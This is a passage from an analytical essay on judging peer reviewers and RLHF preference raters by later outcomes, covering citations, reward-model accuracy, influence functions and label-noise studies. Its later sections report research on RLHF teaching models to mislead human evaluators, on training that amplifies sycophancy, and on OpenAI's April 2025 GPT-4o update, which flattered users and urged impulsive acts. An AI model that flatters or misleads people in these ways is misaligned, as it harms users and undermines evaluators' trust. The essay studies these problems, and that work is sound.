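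*Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2024) notes that surveys, textbooks, datasets and software tools collect more citations than primary research, and that the most cited paper on a subject is rarely the best one. It also shows that early citations predict later ones far better than the place of publication does. Across 3,710 language-technology papers from 2016, citations in 2019 had a correlation of 0.85 with citations in 2017 and 0.07 with having appeared at the field's main conference.

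Church and colleagues treat this as a reason to rely on early citations instead of selective venues when choosing what to read. As a way to find papers that will be cited, it probably works. But whatever fame or fashion did for a paper in its first year it will go on doing in its third, so the 0.85 is partly one bias agreeing with itself. (The 0.07 also has a low ceiling, since a yes-or-no fact about where a paper appeared can't follow large differences among papers at the same conference.)

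Referees' assessments in economics journals can differ systematically from later citations. *Are Referees and Editors in Economics Gender Neutral?* (Card, DellaVigna and colleagues, 2020) found that papers by women received about 25% more citations than similar papers by men. Editors largely followed the referees, so women were 6 percentage points less likely to get an invitation to revise and resubmit than if editors had tried to maximise citations.

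One explanation is that referees hold women to a higher standard. Another is that the women's papers attracted citations for reasons other than quality that the comparison failed to capture, such as a popular topic. If economists tend to under-cite women, the true gap in quality would be larger than 25% suggests. Citations alone can't show which of these is right, because they are one of the two measures in dispute.

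### A good reviewer with a bad record

Four hypothetical papers can illustrate how topic affects an audit. Two are on a crowded topic, where many people are writing papers and need work to cite, and two are on a neglected one.

| Paper | Topic | Quality | Citations | Citations divided by topic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Crowded | Sound | 40 | 1.45 |
| B | Crowded | Flawed | 15 | 0.55 |
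| C | Neglected | Sound | 10 | 1.54 |
| D | Neglected | Flawed | 3 | 0.46 |

One reviewer always ranks sound papers above flawed ones and, between papers of equal quality, prefers the neglected topic, which gives the order C, A, D, B. A second reviewer always prefers the crowded topic and chooses at random between papers on the same topic.

An auditor who judged these two reviewers by citations would keep the one who is worse at telling sound papers from flawed ones. The first reviewer's order matches the citation order in three of the six pairs of papers (50%), the same as guessing, while the second reviewer's matches in five on average (83%). But in the four pairs where one paper is sound and the other flawed, the first reviewer ranks the sound paper higher every time, and the second does so half the time.

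Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its topic is a common correction, and here it works perfectly. After it, the first reviewer matches 83% of pairs and the second 50%. But the correction requires deciding what counts as a topic, and it assumes that work on every topic is equally good on average. If a topic is neglected because little valuable work is being done on it, the corrected figures will overstate the value of that work. The first reviewer's preference for neglected topics is also a view about what science needs more of, and citation counts can't show whether that view is right.

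### An audit of individual reviewers

Outcome audits of individual reviewers are rare. The clearest example is *Anomalies in the peer-review system* (Sikdar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2016), which set out to find the underperforming reviewers and editors of the *Journal of High Energy Physics*. The journal gave the researchers its complete records for 28,871 submissions from 1997 to 2015, with 4,035 reviewers, and they thank it as the only journal willing to do so. Its accepted papers averaged fewer than two reviews, so it is easier to connect a paper's later results with an individual reviewer than at a large conference.

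Sikdar and colleagues counted a paper's citations in its first three years. They defined a reviewer's behaviour as anomalous if the papers the reviewer accepted were little cited or the rejected ones were highly cited. They didn't score each reviewer directly on this, however. They looked for habits that went with poor results, and settled on seven measures:

- how often the reviewer received papers
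- how long the reports took
- how wide a range of topics the papers covered
- how many different editors chose the reviewer
- what share of papers the reviewer accepted
- how long the reviewer took to turn down a request
- how often the reviewer turned one down

Sikdar and colleagues then used an algorithm called k-means to group the reviewers by their habits. They included only reviewers with at least five papers, and at least one acceptance before 2013. Of the two resulting groups, they labelled the smaller one anomalous. It had 339 members, 14.5% of the total. The papers these reviewers accepted received fewer citations than those the others accepted, and the papers they rejected received more.

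This evidence is weaker than it looks. K-means returns as many groups as the user asks for, so finding a second group doesn't show that a distinct class of bad reviewers exists. Sikdar and colleagues also chose the seven habits because they correlated with citations, then checked the groups against citations for the same journal and period. In a fair test, they would choose the habits using data from the early years and check whether those habits predicted results in later years.

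The measure of topic range is the most worrying. A specialist in a small branch of physics reviews papers on few topics, and those papers have few potential readers to cite them, so the specialist could be flagged for the same reason as the careful reviewer in the example above. Sikdar and colleagues note that a narrow range often just means that the reviewer has handled few papers.

*Influence of Reviewer Interaction Network on Long-term Citations* also reports that reviewers who accept or reject nearly everything often misjudge quality. This is almost bound to be true, since a reviewer who accepts everything accepts the weak papers too. An editor can identify these reviewers from their acceptance rates, without any citation data.

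### How many judgements an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether one reviewer's scores have any relation to later citations. A correlation of 0.2 would be respectable, given that the average of several reviewers managed 0.22 for rejected NeurIPS papers. To have an 80% chance of telling 0.2 from zero, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\operatorname{artanh}(0.2)}\right)^2 + 3 \approx 150$$

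papers, all with scores from that one reviewer and known outcomes. Showing that a reviewer with a correlation of 0.2 is better than one with 0.1 takes about 1,200 papers each.

No NeurIPS reviewer in 2014 had more than five papers. The physicists averaged 7.5 over a period of up to 18 years, about a twentieth of the 150 that the easier test requires. With 7.5 papers, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.47, so a true value of 0.2 could easily show up as −0.5 or 0.8. Somebody who reviewed ten papers a year would need 15 years to reach 150, plus a few more for the last papers to gather citations. By then the reviewer may have changed a good deal, so the result might no longer describe them.

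Groups of reviewers are much easier to assess than individuals, because an auditor can pool the papers they reviewed. Card and colleagues compared female and male referees this way and found no difference in how informative their reports were. A journal could also compare junior with senior reviewers, or those who finish in a day with those who take a month. Such a comparison can guide recruitment, but it doesn't justify dropping any particular person.

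### Firmer outcomes

Much of the trouble comes from using citations to measure later results, so it would help to ask reviewers about something that a later experiment can settle. A reviewer might predict whether another laboratory will get the same result when it repeats a published study, or which of two methods will score higher on a stated test. The outcome doesn't depend on how famous the author is or how many people work on the topic. Several of the disagreements among the AI safety researchers who scored Claude's research proposals were about questions that an experiment could settle.

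Many people can also predict the same results. If 50 reviewers each predict the results of the same 100 planned experiments, they produce 5,000 judgements that can be scored, and no reviewer gets an easier set than another. Ordinary review produces only three or four judgements per paper.

Telling a reviewer who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time still takes about 140 yes-or-no predictions, at the same error rates as before. If the experiments give the wrong answer one time in ten, because of small samples or mistakes, it takes about 230. Each prediction gives more information if reviewers state a probability instead of yes or no. The auditor can then score each prediction by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A reviewer who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64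 if it doesn't, and a lower average score is better.

The choice of experiments matters as much as their number. If the organisers run only the ideas that reviewers liked, they will again see results only for selected work, so they should pick at least some of the ideas at random. They also need to measure the outcome itself, rather than rely on a second panel to rate the finished projects. That panel may favour polished writing as much as the first one did, and a reviewer could then earn a good record by sharing its taste.

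Predicting whether findings will hold up or experiments will succeed tests only part of a reviewer's job, which also includes judging which results matter. Some findings hold up but are trivial, and an experiment can be worth running even if it fails. Reviewers who forecast results accurately may therefore still be poor judges of importance. Citations are a flawed measure of importance, but they are often the only later evidence available.

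## Judging raters by the models trained on their labels

A preference rater's labels have later results, though not citations. Developers train a reward model on the labels, use it to train a language model, and release the language model to users. Each step gives the developers a possible outcome proxy: the reward model's accuracy on labels it has not seen, the language model's test scores, and users' reactions.

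### What each outcome inherits from the raters

Accuracy on unseen labels is the easiest measure to obtain. Developers hold back some labels, train the reward model on the rest, and count how often it scores the rater's preferred answer higher in the held-back comparisons. But the same people supplied both sets of labels, so a model does well by agreeing with that group.

In the earlier example, four of the five raters always choose the longer answer, which is better in 70 pairs out of 100. A reward model that preferred longer answers would match those four raters' held-out labels every time and the careful rater's 70% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 94%. A reward model that always found the better answer would score 76%. If the company trained on the careful rater's labels alone, the reward model would improve, but its accuracy on all five raters' held-out labels would fall by 18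 points.

Test scores can be more independent of the raters, because nobody's taste affects the answer to a mathematics problem. But many tests of conversation use a language model as the judge, and its developer may have trained it on human preferences. Users' reactions come directly from people, who may share the raters' habits and have even less reason to check facts.

### One rater in 200

Even an unbiased outcome would be of little use for judging one rater. Suppose 200 raters contribute equally to a dataset, and one rater's error rate rises from 20% to 30%. The error rate of the whole dataset rises by 10/200, or 0.05 percentage points. If the reward model's accuracy is near 75%, testing it on 3,000 items gives a standard error of 0.8 points, about 16 times the rise in the dataset's error rate.

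Suppose accuracy fell by the full 0.05 points. To make that difference twice its standard error, the company would have to test the models from before and after the change on about 6 million items each. Using the same items for both models helps, because their shared successes and failures cancel. If only one model is right on 2% of the items, about 320,000 items would be enough. (This ignores luck in training, which can make two models differ even if they learn from identical data.)

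Liu and colleagues call the trained model's performance an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for one annotator's effort. Liu, Cai and colleagues add that post-training mixes labels from many sources, including AI systems, and conclude that a company cannot use the model's performance to evaluate individual annotators.

In the Dawid-Skene experiment on MultiPref, Huang and colleagues changed how they used the labels of all 227 annotators at once, and Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard rose by only 2.9 points. When they kept the weighting by agreement but left out the step that estimates reliability and infers the labels, the win rate fell by 1.2 points. When they kept that step but left out the weighting, it rose by 1.7 points. If changes across the whole dataset move the score this little, the effect of one annotator's labels will not be visible in it.

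### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can measure how much bad labels matter by reversing some of them and training again. Liu and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 as showing that alignment is highly sensitive to noisy or reversed labels. Newer experiments suggest that reward models are less sensitive than this, at least to random errors.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels at random. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop the paper describes as unlikely to trigger a quality audit. One of the models, DeBERTa, was still over 61% accurate with 30% of labels reversed. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. For DeBERTa, it halved when 16% of labels were reversed, and for the other model, Gemma-2-2B, when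 33% were.

Random errors affect accuracy more slowly because they narrow the gap between two answers without changing which one is ahead, as in the earlier example of labels decided by coin flips. The reward model can therefore still rank the pair correctly.

If the loss of 0.9 points scales down proportionally, the one careless rater in 200 would lower accuracy by less than 0.01 points. Detecting that effect would be even more hopeless than detecting the 0.05 points estimated earlier. Comparing groups of raters is more realistic. If one vendor's raters are wrong on 20% of pairs and another's on 30%, their reward models would differ by about 0.9 points under the same rule of thumb, which a test of about 18,500 items per model could detect.

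*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. Random labels do less damage than reversed ones because about half of them still favour the right answer. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random and to 75.7% when half were. Scores on safety questions fell less, perhaps because people's preferences there are clearer.

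These experiments simulate careless errors, but raters' real errors are probably less random. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that disagreement tends to concentrate on complex or ambiguous prompts. It also argues that training a language model against the reward model amplifies the errors.

Which pairs raters mislabel can matter more to a reward model's accuracy than how many they mislabel. Suppose that the shorter answer is better in 30 pairs out of 100. If raters get 16 labels wrong at random, about five of the errors will fall among those 30 pairs, and the reward model can still learn that the shorter answer is usually better in such pairs. If raters instead make all 16 errors among those 30 pairs because they like long answers, 53% of the labels for those pairs will favour the longer answer. A reward model that can recognise this kind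 of pair will then rank all 30 wrongly, so its accuracy will be 70% instead of the 100% it could reach with random errors.

An auditor also can't assume that a reward model's bias came from its raters. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a model trained on pure noise ordered answers by length. A company that found that its reward model favoured long answers might therefore blame raters who had no such preference.

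*RLTHF* (2025) used a model to flag likely errors in the human labels, then reversed the flagged labels, which made up 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. Measured by win rates, language models trained on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals. *RLTHF* concludes that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. That is plausible, but the result could also mean that the preferences of the judge that decided the win rates are closer to those of the flagging model than to the raters'. The paper then used the altered labels as ground truth for its other experiments.

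### Tracing a model's errors to particular labels

Instead of retraining the reward model without each label, a developer can estimate what would happen. An influence function does this by calculating how a small increase in one label's weight would change the model's errors on a separate validation set. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, write the influence of label $d_i$ as

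$$I(d_i) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d_i)$$

The last term, $\nabla \ell(d_i)$, describes how the label pushes the model's parameters. $H^{-1}$ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrain those parameters, and $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ describes how changing them would affect the validation errors. A positive result means the label makes the reward model worse on the validation set.

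Calculating each label's influence exactly is impractical for a large model. Min and colleagues approximate it and compress the information about each label from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 labels, compression took 11 hours, and calculating the influences then took 92 seconds.

Researchers tested the method by planting errors in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. In one version they reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they reversed 4.2% to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter or agree with the user regardless of accuracy. When a reversed label and an untouched one were picked at random, the reversed one had the higher influence score 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and the other scoring methods they tried reached about 60%.

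An 80% success rate would still leave an auditor with many missed errors and false alarms. If the scores of sound and reversed labels follow bell curves of equal width, an auditor willing to flag a fifth of the sound labels would catch about 64% of the reversed ones. Because reversed labels are rare, fewer than one in five flagged labels would be reversed.

Checking only the labels with the highest scores works better. Min and colleagues applied the length test to the original dataset, without planted errors, and asked people to check the 100 most suspicious labels. The checkers judged 47 to be wrong, 38 correct and 15 ties, compared with 13 wrong among 100 random labels. This is good evidence that the method finds questionable labels in real data, although it again relies on other people's opinions about which labels were wrong.

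None of these tests used real raters with known faults. A company could try to score each rater by averaging the influence of all their labels. If influence scores behaved as they did with the planted length errors, the company would need about 870 labels from each rater to distinguish one with 30% biased labels from one with 20%. That is feasible and far better than looking for the difference in the trained model's test scores. The method would still need a trial with real people, because raters who work on different topics could have different average scores even if they were equally careful.

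The bigger difficulty is choosing the validation set. To find length bias, Min and colleagues chose validation pairs in which the better answer was short. The method worked with as few as 50 validation pairs, but did much worse when those pairs came from a different dataset, HelpSteer2 (62% instead of 80%). If the company drew the validation set from raters who like long answers, the careful rater's labels would appear harmful. Influence functions are therefore a form of the expert check that takes less work but depends just as much on the expert.

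Influence scores might also help a rater improve. Min and colleagues simulated an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, who gave different weights to correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Alice labelled 432 pairs and Bob 8,218. Using the influence scores to adjust Bob's weights raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy by only 2.2%. Bob was also unusually easy to correct, because he scored each quality exactly as Alice did and an algorithm changed his weights for him.

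A more direct method is data valuation, in which the developer trains models with and without a rater's labels, ideally alongside many combinations of other raters' labels, and credits the rater with the average change in performance. Even leaving each of 200 raters out just once takes 200 training runs, and in each run the developer has to detect a performance difference that is probably smaller than 0.01 percentage points.

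### Do better reward models train better language models?

An audit based on the finished language model also assumes that a more accurate reward model produces a better language model. The evidence for this assumption depends on how the developer uses the reward model.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones. It then used each reward model for best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers (16 here) and the reward model picks one. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. This is reassuring but not very surprising, since picking the best of four answers is similar to picking the best of 16.

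Reinforcement learning gave a weaker result. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Very poor reward models produced worse language models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good ones, provided they suited the language model. Some of the highest scorers did badly because their developers had built them from a different base model from the language model's or trained them on different prompts.

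In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model separately with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The language model's reward rose steadily in both cases, but its performance on other tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

Lai and colleagues attribute this to judgements that are right for the wrong reason. In their example, a user describes a presentation that went terribly, and the reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer but cites the answer's bullet points as the reason. A language model trained on such judgements may learn to write bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a faulty reason, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Gemini 3 Pro judged which reasons were faulty by comparing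 them with reference explanations it had written, so these percentages partly reflect its own preferences.

Across Lai and colleagues' seven reward models, ordinary benchmark accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained language model. Counting only choices with sound reasons raised the correlations to between 0.92 and 0.96. However, with so few models, an observed correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. The results also depend heavily on one model, RRM-32B. Among the other six, whose results Lai and colleagues print in full, ordinary accuracy correlates at 0.65 to 0.81 with the language model's average score. Ordinary accuracy may therefore be a fair guide most of the time but occasionally miss a reward model that produces a very poor language model.

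The answer can also depend on when training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained language models with two versions of a reward model that reasons before it judges. The language model trained with the version that had extra training as a judge peaked at a rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. The one trained with the off-the-shelf version was rated 542 at that step. A company that compared only the final models would pick the off-the-shelf judge, while one that kept the best checkpoint would pick the judge with extra training.

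*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for some of these failures. It proves that training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same score, the language model changes very slowly.

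Their lower bound on training time grows in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores across the language model's likely answers. If noisy labels halved every gap between scores, the variance would fall to a quarter and the bound would rise by about 59%. Developers usually rescale scores, which would undo the shrinkage if it were uniform, but not if it affected some types of answer more than others. Because the variance depends on the language model's answers, the best reward model for one language model may train another poorly.

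*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the trained model the "proxy gap". It reports that its own benchmark predicts that quality much better than others do. Malik et al. and Lai et al. also present their benchmarks as improvements. Even if these claims are right, an auditor would still be judging raters through two uncertain steps, from labels to reward model and from reward model to language model.

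### When the right answer is known

Judging raters by results works best on tasks with checkable answers, because they show whether people approve of the correct ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems were right. RLHF made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People also became more likely to accept a wrong answer, by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

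Lai and colleagues found a similar split with language models in place of human judges. The table compares the language model before training with two trained versions. One learned from a reward model trained only to choose the right answer, and the other from a reward model also trained to give sound reasons.

| Test | Who or what decides | Before training | Trained on choices only | Trained on choices and reasons |
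|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Language model | 72.8 | 84.3 | 89.2 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | Language model | 26.5 | 53.1 | 59.5 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Known answer | 67.6 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Automatic tests | 50.8 | 47.4 | 51.5 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | Automatic check | 32.0 | 30.3 | 26.9 |

The judges liked both trained versions much better, but the versions were mostly no better, and sometimes worse, on tasks with a definite answer. This shows that a rater could look excellent by one outcome and harmful by another. It doesn't prove that the judges were fooled, since they weren't judging those tasks, and training on general conversation can erode mathematical skill for other reasons.

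The most extreme figures come from robotics. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared people's preferences with the true reward in two datasets of a simulated robot hand. The preferences contradicted the reward in 60% of cases in one dataset and 55% in the other. Carelessness alone would push the figure only towards 50%. If the excess isn't chance, people were probably looking for something the reward doesn't measure, such as smooth movement. An auditor who treated the reward as the truth would judge these raters to be worse than chance, even if they had answered the question they thought they were asked.

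When a question has a correct answer, the auditor doesn't need to train a model. Comparing each rater's choices with the correct answers, as with gold questions, takes much less work. But the result may not carry over to questions without a correct answer, where companies need raters most. A rater who is good at spotting programming errors may not be good at telling sympathy from flattery.

### When people prefer to be agreed with

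Sycophancy is a well-studied case in which raters' preferences and later outcomes can share a bias. Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after adjusting for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites this finding and works out how training can enlarge a small preference of this kind.

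Their analysis starts from a standard result. If the language model begins with probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, ideal training against the reward $r$ changes this to

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard the developer optimises. Suppose a user has stated a false belief, and that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time. The reward model then learns a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, in favour of agreement. If all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{\beta}$. A model that originally agreed 30% of the time will agree 39% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 76% with $\beta = 5$ and 96% with $\beta = 10$. A modest tilt among raters has become almost total agreement.

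Shapira and colleagues show that, under weak optimisation, whether training increases or reduces agreement depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer over the correcting one, not simply on which type of answer wins more often. Say raters favour the agreeing answer by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten, and the correcting answer by 95 to 5 in the tenth. The average is then slightly negative because the one strong preference outweighs the nine weak ones, so training would begin by reducing agreement. An auditor who only counted how often each rater chose the agreeing answer could therefore misjudge the effect on the model.

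To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the answers with public reward models, and the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Best-of-N sampling increased agreement with the user's mistake on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

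The reward models scored correction higher on most questions, and the overall effect of training depends on the mix of prompts. The experiment also doesn't show that raters caused the high scores for confident mistakes, because a reward model that can't identify the right answer might score such mistakes highly even if the raters didn't favour them.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias may be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief and prefer the answer that seems right to them. A company could test this conjecture by having both the prompt's writer and an independent rater judge the same pairs of answers. If they are right, user feedback would be an especially poor standard for judging raters, because users judge the answers to their own questions.

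### OpenAI's April 2025 update

Something like this happened in ChatGPT after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind it, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

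The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because these are the company's own early explanations and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations.

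The reason OpenAI's checks failed is clearer. Before the release, the company gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. Its measures in such tests include thumbs-up ratings and choices between two answers. The users seemed to like the new model, but a preference for agreeable answers would have raised both the reward in training and the scores in this test. The results of OpenAI's other behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

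Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. They were a minority voice against positive test results, and OpenAI released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. An audit that scored the testers by how well they predicted users' first reactions would have marked down the ones who had noticed something. (They had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style.)

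OpenAI also monitored user feedback, among other signals, after the release, and within two days it was clear that something was wrong. User feedback therefore had some value, but the averages in the small test had not shown the problem that appeared in wider use. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and would be willing to block a release over testers' concerns, even if users' reactions looked good. Long-term satisfaction may be a less biased outcome, but it takes longer to measure and is even harder to trace back to an individual rater.
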